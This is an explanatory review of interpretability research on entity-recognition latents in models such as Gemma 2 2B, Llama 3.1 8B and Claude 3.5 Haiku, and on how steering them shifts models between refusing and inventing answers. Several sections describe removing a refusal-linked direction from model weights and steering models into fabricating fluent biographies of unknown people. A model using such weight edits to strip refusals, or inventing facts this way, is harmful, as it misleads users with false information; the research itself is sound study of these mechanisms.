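The search covers more than 400,000 latents, about 16,000 in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Ranking them by their worst score across the four types of name protects well against flukes. With 500 known and 500 unknown names of each type, the best score by chance among 400,000 meaningless latents would be about 0.15 on a single type, but only about 0.06 when each latent is scored on its worst of four. The ranking does not protect against other differences between known and unknown names that hold for all four types, such as spelling or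 fame.

### Where the best latents are

In Gemma 2 2B, the separation scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The most general latents are also in the middle layers. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, report that the chosen known latent is in layer 13 and the unknown latent is in layer 15. They reproduce the latents' separation of the two groups using the original names and labels.

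Ferrando and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy, with specialised latents in early layers and general ones later. A simpler explanation for the rise is that the model first has to combine the parts of the name. "Jordan" could refer to a country or a basketball player until attention brings in "Michael".

They found the same concentration in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, using SAEs from a different collection. So the pattern doesn't depend on Google's models or on how Google trained its SAEs.

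In Gemma 2 2B, the known latent fires on "LeBron James" and "San Francisco", and the unknown latent on "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues also show both latents' activations on machine-written sentences about companies, landmarks and invented places, which suggests that the latents cover more than players, films, cities and songs. The paper gives no scores for these sentences, so this is weaker evidence than the results on those four types.

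### Two detectors or one axis

This search produces two latents, each with its own direction. They are like the separate positive and negative directions for sentiment, p and n, and unlike the single axis y. A name can activate one latent, both or neither.

That doesn't tell us how the model stores the distinction. Tamoyan and colleagues trained ordinary linear probes and found that the known and unknown scores were mirror images. This has to happen, because a probe has only one output and the two scores of any single detector add up to zero. The SAE search returns two detectors because it picks a separate latent for each score, while a probe returns one axis however the model stores the distinction. As with sentiment, whether one axis or two detectors is the better description depends on what later parts of the model use.

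### Songs released after training

Labels based on a model's answers are imperfect, so it helps to have names that the model can't know. Ferrando and colleagues collected 283 titles of songs released after August 2024, the knowledge cutoff they give for the models. The last column subtracts both shares from 100% to give the minimum share of songs on which neither latent fires. The true share is higher if both latents fire on any of the songs.

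| Model | Known latent fires | Unknown latent fires | Neither fires, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 76% | 10.6% |

The unknown latent fires much more often than the known one in all three models. This supports the interpretation, particularly because these labels depend on release dates and not on the model's answers.

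In the same test, the unknown latent in Gemma 2 2B fails to fire on 47% of songs the model cannot have encountered. Some of these misses may come from the titles, since songwriters reuse titles and many are ordinary phrases. A new song called "Stay", for example, has a title that would appear in any model's training data. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may overlap with the training data. Such overlap could also explain why the known latent fires on 22% of the songs in Gemma 2 9B. A comparison with equally ordinary titles of famous older songs would have shown how much of the result depends on the song and how much on the wording of its title.

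### Predictable tokens

A latent might respond to how predictable a token is. After "Michael", the token "Jordan" is fairly likely, while the end of an unfamiliar name is usually hard to predict. Ferrando and colleagues call this the token likelihood hypothesis. To test it, they ran the models on general web text and compared each latent's activation with the probability the model had given the current token based on the preceding tokens.

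| Model | Latent | Share of tokens where it fires | Correlation with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Known | 0.6% | 0.067 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unknown | 0.5% | 0.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Known | 0.9% | 0.062 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unknown | 0.9% | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Known | 0.2% | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unknown | 2.6% | 0.047 |

They call these correlations negligible and add that the latents fire on only a small fraction of tokens. The second argument is better, because ordinary text is full of predictable tokens. The known latents fire on less than 1% of all tokens, so predictability alone can't trigger them.

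The correlations are less convincing than they look, because a latent that is nearly always silent can't correlate strongly with anything that varies from token to token. If a latent is simply on or off and fires on a share q of tokens, its correlation with the probability is

D × √(q(1 − q)),

where D is how much more predictable the tokens are where it fires, measured in standard deviations. For q = 0.006 the square root is 0.077, so a correlation of 0.067 means that D is about 0.87. That is a large difference. By the same calculation D is about 0.66 for the known latent in Gemma 2 9B, but only 0.07 in Llama.

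The hypothesis predicts a negative correlation for the unknown latents, and no model shows one. Ferrando and colleagues do write that these latents tend to fire on less predictable tokens, but they describe the effect as modest. The results therefore mostly count against the hypothesis for unknown latents. Predictability may still be part of the explanation for the known latents in the two Gemma models. A more direct test would compare known and unknown names whose last tokens are equally predictable.

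### Strange-looking names

Unknown names may also look different from known ones, which is a serious problem for studies that use invented names. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly. One SAE latent in layer 22 fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones.

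However, they could also classify 83% of the names correctly from the length of the vector that the model looks up for the name's token, before any layer processes it. "Norlandia" can clearly stand out without the model recognising it as unfamiliar. Galeone and colleagues also found an attention head that separated obscure real names from common ones almost perfectly, so the invented spellings probably don't fully explain the results.

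The same issue affects a later use of the separation score. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) wanted to make chat models forget a person by changing how their activations represent the name. To find known and unknown latents in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, they used real names as the known group and invented names as the unknown group. The model can't know facts about someone who doesn't exist, so the labels no longer depend on lucky guesses. But a latent that scores well might detect made-up names rather than names the model doesn't know.

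Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tried to measure how large this effect is in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. He compared well-known names, obscure real names and invented ones, using a measure of how activity spreads across the units of an MLP layer. The measure separated well-known from invented names with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. Obscure and invented names should be about equally unfamiliar, so a pure measure of familiarity would give 0.5 for them, but Brzezinka's measure gave 0.70 to 0.82. Some of that may be real familiarity with obscure people, and Brzezinka treats the figure as an upper limit on what the form of a name contributes. The measure also separated well-known from obscure real names, and invented spellings can't explain that result.

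The Wikidata set is a good choice in this respect because its unknown names belong to real people and things. Rare names still tend to contain rare tokens, and Ferrando and colleagues did not match the known and unknown names for token rarity. The location of the latents gives some reassurance that they detect more than unusual tokens. A token's identity is available from the start, so a latent that only detected unusual tokens should do well in the first layers, but the scores keep rising until about layer 9.

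### Fame

Fame is harder to rule out as an explanation. Famous names appear often in training text, and models know more facts about them. A latent that only tracked how often a name appeared in training would therefore also separate the known names from the unknown ones. Because the comparison leaves out names between these two groups, it can't show whether a familiarity signal varies by degree, let alone whether it increases with fame.

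In July 2026, Brzezinka built a finer scale in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*. The dataset has 1,440 Polish names, divided equally among athletes, cities, writers and musicians. For each type, he ranked real names by a year of page views on Polish Wikipedia and took 30 from each tenth of the ranking. He added 60 invented names per type, with about the same number of tokens as the real ones.

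He then asked twelve chat models a short question about each name and read the activations at the last token of the question. He trained a linear probe to separate the most popular 30% of names from the invented ones, and used its output on the real names as the familiarity score. The table gives the rank correlation between this score and page views, averaged over the four types.

| Family | Polish training | Models | Correlation with page views |
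|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Central to the family | 4 (1.5B to 11B) | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM | Added to existing models | 3 (4B to 12B) | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 | Part of a multilingual mix | 2 (4B and 12B) | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | Part of a multilingual mix | 3 (1.7B to 14B) | −0.01 to 0.11 |

Model size explains little of this. The smallest Bielik model follows page views far better than Qwen3-14B, which is nine times as large. All seven models with a Polish focus score higher than the five without, but models in the same family share much of their training, so this is closer to comparing four families than twelve models.

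Comparing models before and after extra training is more informative. Two of the PLLuM models started as Mistral-NeMo-12B and Llama 3.1 8B. Extra training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in the first and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the second. The names, tokenizer and architecture stayed the same, so the increase must have come from the added training text rather than the form of the names.

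This is good evidence that models have a graded signal of familiarity, at least when their training data includes enough text about the names. It doesn't separate fame from knowledge, because more Polish text means both more mentions of a name and more facts about it. The score isn't simply a measure of fame either, since even the highest correlation, 0.57, accounts for only about a third of the variation in rank.

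The values for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are low even though the probes do separate real from invented names in these models. On names the probe hadn't seen, the AUROC was 0.87 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.86 for Qwen3-14B. One possible reason is that the probe learned a different cue in each family. If a model knows little about Polish athletes, the form of a name may be the easiest way to tell whether it is real, and form has little to do with page views. A classifier that saw only patterns of letters reached an AUROC of 0.786, so recognition may still explain part of the probes' performance in both models, but less than their AUROCs alone suggest.

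Page views are also only a rough measure of what was in a model's training data. *Think Before You Link* (2026) compared 15 measures of how rare an entity is by taking the rarest 5% according to each. On average, two such lists shared only 37% of their combined entries. For example, the article on the Pittsburgh synagogue shooting had 88,000 page views, but Wikidata contains few links for it. The use of page views may therefore be partly why Brzezinka's study didn't find a stronger correlation.

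None of this tests the SAE latents directly. A direct test would compare names that are equally famous but differ in whether the model can recall facts about them. Without that test, we can't rule out that the latents Ferrando and colleagues found respond to familiarity with a name instead of to the facts the model has stored about it.

### Was a sparse autoencoder needed?

Ferrando and colleagues had labels for their names, so they could have computed a mean difference or trained a probe. Two large comparisons from 2025 suggest that either method would have detected the groups at least as well.

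*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 500 concepts in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Wu and co-author Geiger had earlier defended DAS. For each concept, language models wrote passages with and without it, and each method had to identify which unseen passages contained it. The supervised methods had 144 labelled examples per concept.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
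| Mean difference | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 |

Much of the bad news about SAEs comes from the last row, which has little bearing on the entity latents. The method in that row relies on automatic descriptions of what each latent detects, and Wu and colleagues attribute part of its failure to poor descriptions. Ferrando and colleagues chose their latents using labels, so their method belongs in the third row, which scored slightly below the simpler directions. The word-count result shows that many of these concepts were easy to detect, but a word counter would do much worse on names missing from its training data.

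Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on 113 classification datasets. This was also a MATS project, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this and the entity study. The researchers trained classifiers on small groups of latents, usually 16 or 128, and compared them with logistic regression and four other methods on the full activations. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best method, once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without. Including SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average result. They also did not help on average when examples were few or classes were unbalanced, and they did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

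Individual latents can also be narrower than they seem. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. An entity latent that works in English prompts might also do worse in other languages. Brzezinka's probes kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC when he switched the question between Polish and English but kept the same name. When he also tested on new names, the probes for the Bielik models kept at least 98%, but those for the Gemma-4 models kept only 74% to 93%.

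SAEs still have uses despite these results. *Position* (2025) argues that they are weaker tools for acting on a concept a researcher already has in mind, but good ones for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. The entity study falls between these two uses because it specified the contrast between known and unknown names in advance, but used directions the SAE had already learned without labels.

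A single latent that separates known from unknown names is more informative about the model than a probe with the same accuracy. A probe on Gemma 2 2B adjusts 2,304 weights to fit the labels. Picking one latent out of 400,000 amounts to about 19 yes-or-no choices, which leaves far less room to construct a direction that fits the labels but plays little part in the model's computation. The same reasoning applies to k-means in the sentiment study, which separated positive from negative adjectives without seeing the labels.

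Latents may also be less likely to reproduce mistakes in the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, found a latent that fires on ungrammatical sentences, and it helped them notice that many labels in a well-known grammar dataset were wrong. Logistic regression could also find the errors, but on the mislabelled sentences alone, the latent matched the corrected labels more often than the regression, which had been trained on the faulty ones. Some of the known and unknown labels are certainly wrong, so this could be a real advantage for the entity latents.

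The comparison is less settled for changing a model's output. In AxBench, steering along the mean difference worked better than steering with SAE latents, but asking for the concept in the prompt beat both by a wide margin. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later used supervision to choose and label latents, and came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a light fine-tuning method. This suggests that the AxBench comparison partly measured how people select latents.

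Ferrando and colleagues compared their SAE latents with random ones, but not with a mean difference or a probe fitted to the same names. Che and Li computed mean differences between known and unknown names, and found that these directions affect a chat model's answers differently from the SAE latents.

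## Steering a model between refusing and inventing an answer

A latent can separate known from unknown names without affecting what the model does with them. To test for an effect, Ferrando and colleagues turned their sentences into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", and gave them to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They had found the latents in the base version, which has only learned to continue text. Google trained the chat version to decline some questions it can't answer, for example by replying that it has no access to real-time information. This is a knowledge refusal rather than a safety refusal.

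### Refusals in Gemma 2 2B

The test used 100 questions about names the model doesn't know. The researchers added a multiple of a latent's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's instruction. They then searched each answer for stock refusal phrases. As a control, they repeated this with ten random latents from the same layer at the same strength.

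Without steering, the model refused some questions and answered the rest. Adding the unknown latent raised the refusal rate to nearly 100% for all four types of name, and the random latents had no comparable effect. Adding the known latent lowered the refusal rate only slightly.

For example, the unsteered model refuses to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, but it invents an answer when the researchers add the known latent. Adding the unknown latent can make the model refuse a question about a famous player. The Wilson Brown example is not typical, because adding the known latent prevented few refusals over the whole set.

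The researchers also removed the unknown latent's direction d from the model's weights. They took every matrix that writes to the residual stream and subtracted from each of its rows w the part that lies along d:

w → w − (w · d)d.

After this change, no matrix could write along the direction d at any token, and refusals fell sharply. The technique comes from Arditi and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that a single direction controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests.

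Removing the direction is better evidence than steering in one respect, because the experimenter doesn't choose a strength. But it removes the direction in every layer and at every token, so the drop in refusals doesn't show that the refusals depended on the signal at the name. Later layers might use the same direction to produce a refusal. The paper also has no comparison with removing a random latent's direction.

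Because searching for stock phrases is a crude way to count refusals, Che and Li repeated the steering on 400 questions and had a language model judge whether each response gave a real answer. Steering with the unknown latent raised refusals from 33.0% to 79.0%. The original phrase rule would have counted 92.3% of the steered responses as refusals, presumably because some contain a refusal phrase and then answer anyway. Refusals increased for every type of name, by amounts ranging from 42 percentage points for songs to 52 for films.

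### Larger models

The results in Gemma 2 9B were similar but weaker. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the unknown latent raised refusals and removing its direction lowered them, but adding the known latent did not lower them, even though Llama already refused a large share of the questions about unknown names and so could have refused fewer. Either the known latent is a poor match for whatever Llama uses to recognise names, or a stronger recognition signal isn't enough to make Llama answer.

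Vicentino's replication, *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), looked for the same kind of latent in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained for reasoning. The best one separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with it had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge.

Ablating 200 latents together did have an effect, four to eight standard deviations larger than that of ablating 200 random ones, but it made the answers worse. On known names, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to zero. A larger effect than the random control's shows that the latents matter for something, but the experimenter still has to read the answers to find out what. The model also got only 8% right to begin with, so it had little knowledge for better-placed refusals to protect.

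### How large the push was

Ferrando and colleagues chose steering strengths between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the activation itself. This is a serious objection to the steering results, because steering this strongly weakens the other information at a token as well as adding the new signal. The model's layers rescale an activation to a standard size before they use it. If the added vector is twice as long as the activation and at right angles to it, the sum is √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24 times as long as the original, so rescaling shrinks everything the activation originally held to about 45% of its former size. Random latents cause the same shrinkage, so it can't be the whole explanation for the results, but the model is still far from its normal operation.

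Che and Li measured how far steering moved the unknown latent. A strength of 400 should nominally raise it by 400, but the latent's encoder and decoder directions aren't exactly the same. When they ran the SAE on the altered activations, the latent's median had risen by only about 113, from 4.8 to 117.8. That is still nearly four times the highest value they saw on 400 unedited questions, which was 31.7.

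Ferrando and colleagues show what happens at other steering strengths for one question, which asks where a player called Leo Barnhorst was born. Gemma 2 2B doesn't recognise his name. The middle column gives an estimate of the unknown latent's value, based on Che and Li's measurements and assuming it starts at the median.

| Strength | Estimated value | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Berlin, Germany |
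| 100 | 33 | Germany |
| 200 and 300 | 61 and 90 | Refusal: no access to real-time information |
| 400 | 118 | Refusal: no information about such a player |
| 500 | 146 | Describes him as a professional soccer player |
| 600 | 174 | Refusal: unable to give his birthplace |
| 700 | 203 | Asks for the correct spelling |
| 800 to 1,000 | 231 to 287 | Renames him Leo Barnhart, a soccer player |
| 1,100 | 316 | Connects Leo Barnhart with baseball |
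| 1,200 | 344 | A stray word fragment, then a refusal |

Steering at a strength of 100 takes the latent to about the top of its natural range and only makes the answer vaguer. The model first refuses at 200, which takes the latent to roughly twice its natural maximum. At 500 it doesn't refuse, although 500 is within the range used in the main experiment. Above 600 it begins to garble the name. One question isn't enough to establish the thresholds, but these responses provide no evidence that the latent causes refusals at values it reaches without steering.

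### Values the model produces itself

Che and Li tested this on 400 new questions about unknown names, changing the unknown latent only at the last token of the name. Setting it to 15.5, near the top of its usual range, moved refusals from 37.0% to 38.5%, with a 95% interval for the change of −1.2 to 4.2 points. Setting it to 117.8, the value the original steering reaches, brought refusals to 49.0%.

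Even the extreme value added only 12 points when applied at the name, compared with 46 when Che and Li steered every token from the name to the end of the prompt. The two figures come from different samples of questions, but the difference is too large to be due to sampling. About three quarters of the effect seems to depend on the later tokens, where the model is about to answer. A direction that only made refusal words more likely could work there, even if it had little to do with names.

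A fairer test swaps the latent's natural values between questions. Che and Li paired questions of the same form, one about a known name and one about an unknown name. They set the latent on the known name to its value on the unknown name to see whether refusals rose, then did the reverse. They also tested the mean difference between known and unknown names at layer 15. The table gives each change in refusals as a share of the natural gap between the two groups, which was 27.7 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 44.8 in Llama 3.1 8B.

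| What the swap changes | Refusals gained by known names | Refusals lost by unknown names |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown latent, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known latent, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Mean difference, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Mean difference, Llama | 89% | 7% |

The figures for the latents are imprecise because there are only 148 pairs in Gemma. None of them is clearly different from zero, but the interval around the 12% estimate extends to 34%, and the interval around the 20% estimate extends to 39%. Each latent may therefore contribute modestly, but neither accounts for most of the difference between the two groups.

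The mean difference does much better than the latents, so the latents' weak results don't show that recognition is irrelevant to refusal. The two models behave in opposite ways. In Llama, giving a known name the value of an unknown one produces almost the full refusal rate, while the reverse swap has little effect. This would make sense if Llama held the signal in several places and any one of them could trigger a refusal. In Gemma, removing the signal has the larger effect, as it would if a refusal needed several signals together.

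Both patterns depend on changing a single token in a single layer, which may understate a direction's effect. As a check, Che and Li fitted another direction in Gemma to prompts that told the model either to answer or to refuse. Raising this direction to a natural value at one token increased refusals by 29 percentage points, so an edit of normal size can have a large effect. Setting it to zero at one token lowered refusals by only 5 points, while ablating it at every token and every layer lowered them by 45. This may partly explain why removing the unknown latent's direction from all the weights had a large effect, while swapping the latent's value at the name had little.

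### A signal that predates refusal training

The SAEs that supplied the latents were trained only on the base model's activations on ordinary text. Their directions still affect whether the chat model refuses, a behaviour it learned later. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms. Tracking which names it recognises is useful to a base model, because it can continue with facts after a familiar name but has to guess after an unfamiliar one. Chat training would then only need to connect this signal to refusals.

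The researchers first searched for latents that separate names by the facts the base model could complete, and only afterwards looked at refusals. This order also removes a possible circularity. If they had searched the chat model for latents that separate refused questions from answered ones, they might have found a latent for refusing.

Still, transfer between the two models is weaker evidence than it seems. Fine-tuning often changes a model's weights only a little, so most base-model directions should still do something similar in the chat model. The unknown latent might already make phrases like "it is not known" more likely in the base model. If so, steering the chat model with it would produce refusals even if chat training had built no special connection to it. Steering the base model and reading its output would help show whether the effect was there before chat training.

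In Gemma 2 2B, Galeone and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between a direction for detecting invented names and a direction for refusing, and found 0.12 both before and after chat training. They conclude that pretraining sets this geometry. But they computed both directions from the model's output weights for selected words, such as "Unfortunately" and "cannot". The result therefore mostly shows that chat training left those weights unchanged, and gives little information about how the model connects names to refusals.

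A model can recognise names without having a habit of refusing. Brzezinka could read familiarity with Polish names from the activations of Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B, yet none of the three refused once in 1,600 answers. Gemma-4-12B did refuse, in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people but only 3% of those about cities, so the habit depends on more than recognition.

### Attention to the name

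Ferrando and colleagues propose a mechanism based on how models recall facts. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads copy facts about the name from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The researchers confirmed this outline in Gemma 2 by patching activations from prompts with known names into prompts with unknown names.

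Two of the fact-copying heads, head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20, promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and "Westfalen" and "German" for the German town of Detmold. Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. A head computes its key for a name from the activation at the name's position, so a recognition signal in that activation could change how much the head attends to the name.

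When applied at the last token of the name, the unknown latent lowered attention to known names and the known latent raised attention to unknown ones, as expected. The researchers compared the average change in attention across later heads with the change from each of ten random latents, using 100 prompts. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons were statistically significant.

| Model | Known latent raises attention | Unknown latent lowers attention |
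|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

These tests are more convincing than the refusal tests in one way, because they used a strength of 100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama. In Gemma 2 2B, that puts the unknown latent at about its natural maximum, whereas the refusal tests put it at about four times that. The exception is the top unknown latent in Gemma 2 9B, which did no better than chance, though the second-ranked one passed nine of the ten tests.

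The link between attention and refusal is much less certain. In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown latent raised refusals but did not reliably lower attention. In Llama, the known latent raised attention in most tests but did not lower refusals. These mismatches don't settle the question, because the refusal tests used chat models and, at least in Gemma, much stronger steering. A direct test would steer the chat model while holding attention to the name fixed, and check whether refusals still change. Reading fewer facts from a name also doesn't fully explain why a model refuses, since it could guess instead, as base models do.

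An experiment by Che and Li also counts against a large role for the known latent in recall. They wrote 500 pairs of questions that differ only in whether they use a common or a rare name for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and increased the known latent's value. Copying the whole activation at the name's last token from the common version into the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the known latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The activation at that token therefore contains the information that helps recall, but little or none of it is in this latent.

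Galeone and colleagues amplified an SAE latent for invented names by up to 50 times in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and refusals did not change. This may be because the latent is in layer 22, after both fact-copying heads have attended to the name. Ferrando's unknown latent is in layer 15, before those heads. Position can't be the only problem, though, because steering with the difference between the model's average activations for invented and real names also failed. That direction separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less.

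Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." and measured the logit difference between "Yes" and "No". Steering with the unknown latent lowered this difference for known names, while the known latent raised it for unknown names, an effect they describe as slight. The model already favoured "Yes" for unknown names, so the known latent only reinforced that answer. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern.

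### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic gave a different account of the same behaviour in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025. Its researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a network that approximates the model's MLP layers using sparse features, which are comparable to SAE latents. This let them trace which features raise or lower one another's activations on a given prompt.

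When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him. Three groups of features seem to produce this response:

1. "Can't answer" features push towards an apology. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant switch them on, so refusing is the default.
2. "Unknown name" features add to this push. They also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.
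3. "Known answer" and "known entity" features suppress both of the other groups. Michael Jordan's name activates them, and Batkin's doesn't.

On this account, Haiku refuses a question about a stranger by default and needs a special signal to answer one about Michael Jordan. Anthropic called this default counter-intuitive in a summary for general readers.

Interventions supported most of the account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the "unknown name" features alone did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to set the features well above their natural values, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The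 objection to the size of the steering in Gemma therefore applies here too.

The circuit may also explain how a model can invent an answer without steering. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one he didn't write. Some "known" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and suppressing them strongly enough made it refuse. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Haiku declined to name a paper, and the same features were inactive.

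The two accounts agree that models have separate signals for familiar and unfamiliar names, and that strengthening the familiar one can turn a refusal into an invented answer. They differ on which signal has more influence. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown latent had a large effect and the known latent a small one. In Haiku, the known features could turn a refusal into an invented answer, but the unknown features failed to cause a refusal. The interventions may explain part of this difference, because Anthropic's researchers changed groups of features, while Ferrando and colleagues changed one latent at a time. The models' chat training probably differs as well, since refusal seems to be a weaker default in Gemma 2 2B than in Haiku. Gemma refuses only about a third of questions about unknown names.

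The proposed mechanisms also differ, but both could be right. Anthropic's method doesn't trace why a head attends where it does, so it would have missed an effect of recognition on attention. Ferrando and colleagues did not look for features that make the model apologise when it fails to recognise a name. A model could read fewer facts from an unfamiliar name and also fail to suppress its default refusal.

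If a model invents an answer simply because something suppresses its refusal, it needs no feature that signals invention. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a search consistent with this. Among the 32,768 latents of an SAE, one promoted the opening word of refusals and carried the causal effect of the refusal direction. The latents most associated with wrong answers responded only to topics, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer. A failed search in one layer is weak evidence that no invention signal exists. The latent for the opening word also illustrates that steering near the end of a prompt can cause a refusal just by changing how the answer starts.

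The default also responds to things other than names. An August 2025 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that asking Haiku to play a young child strengthens a feature for "I don't know", even when the model can answer the question. Activity in such a feature therefore doesn't always mean that the model lacks the answer.

### One familiarity direction in Gemma-4-12B

Brzezinka produced the largest reported changes, both towards refusing and towards inventing an answer, without using an SAE. He asked Gemma-4-12B in Polish who 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones were. He computed a familiarity direction by subtracting the mean activation for the obscure and invented athletes from the mean for the well-known ones, at the last token of the question in layer 30. He then added multiples of this direction at every token while the model wrote its answer.

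| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Steering strength | Refusals with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 0.24 | −24 | 1.00 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.73 | +8 | 0.00 |

Across 13 strengths, the model refused steadily more often as he pushed well-known names towards "unfamiliar", and steadily less often as he pushed unknown names towards "familiar". In the second case, it wrote fluent biographies of people it knew nothing about. The results held when he sampled five answers per name with some randomness. With steering, the model refused 97.6% of the time for well-known athletes and about 2% of the time for unknown names.

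Brzezinka measures steering strength in units of the activation's length divided by √3,840 (about 62). A strength of 8 is therefore 13% of the activation's length and a strength of −24 is 39%, while Ferrando and colleagues use about 200%. Brzezinka's steering is much weaker by this measure, but it applies to every token, including those in the answer.

As a control, Brzezinka added three random directions of the same length. They never caused a refusal, but they made the output repetitive, shifted it out of Polish or turned it into a jumble of tokens. At the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, every output with a random direction broke down in one of these ways, and no output with the familiarity direction did. The control shows that disturbing the model doesn't generally cause refusals. But it is a poor test of whether the familiarity direction is special, because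 a model that can't write Polish can't write a refusal in Polish. Brzezinka calls the control coarse for a similar reason.

Surprisingly, even a random push of 13% breaks the model. Perhaps a few very large entries account for most of the activation's length, so the push is large relative to the many small entries. If so, the 13% figure understates how strong the intervention is. A better control would be another direction computed from the difference between two groups of names, such as footballers and swimmers, that leaves the output readable.

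Two results make it less likely that the familiarity direction is just a refusal direction. Brzezinka computed a separate refusal direction in layer 44 from the difference between refused and answered questions about unfamiliar athletes. Its cosine similarity with the familiarity direction is only −0.14, though this is not conclusive by itself because the two directions come from different layers. Steering with the refusal direction also has different effects. Pushing against it lowered the refusal rate on unfamiliar names from 0.73 to 0.36, but pushing along it had no effect on well-known ones.

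Some evidence suggests that familiarity affects refusals even without steering. Among well-known athletes, the model tended to refuse when its activations showed less familiarity with the name (AUROC 0.91 for a probe). Familiarity hardly predicted refusals for obscure and invented athletes, although steering along the direction still completely controlled whether the model refused.

The experiment covers one model and one type of name, and Brzezinka tested the steering on the same athletes he used to compute the direction. When he computed the direction from only some of the athletes, it separated the rest about as well, with an AUROC of 0.800 against 0.802, but he did not repeat the steering with that direction. He also did not swap natural values at the end of the question, the kind of test in which the Gemma 2 latents did poorly.

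## Whether recognising a name predicts a correct answer

A language model can recognise the footballer Robert Lewandowski and still credit him with a world championship he never won. Small Polish models often make this kind of mistake. Separate tests are therefore needed for whether the model recognises the name, whether it holds the fact needed to answer, and whether its answer is correct. The known and unknown latents concern only name recognition. Under the two-fact rule behind them, a player counts as known if the model gets his birthplace and team right, even if it cannot give his date of birth.

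A model can also give a wrong answer even when its activations contain traces of the right one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 factual questions each. When a model got the first token of the answer wrong, they checked whether the right token scored higher in the middle layers than up to eight answers to other questions of the same type. It did in a substantial share of the failures. In most of the models, raising the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers made it the top choice in most failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. Some of the traces may reflect how common an answer is, since "London" could beat the alternatives whatever name was in the question.

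### Latents that signal uncertainty

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that predict whether an answer will be wrong. They asked chat models questions from their dataset of names, dropped those that a model refused to answer, and compared the ones it got right with the ones it got wrong. They read the activations at the word "model" in the fixed text between the user's question and the answer. They chose this token because they expected it to carry information from the question, much as commas carry information about sentiment. It comes after the whole question, so it can carry information about both the name and the requested fact.

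Gemma Scope has no SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so they used the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, with an SAE for layer 13 of 18. A latent might be active before every answer but more strongly before the wrong ones. Instead of counting how often each latent fires, they therefore compared its average values with a t-statistic:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

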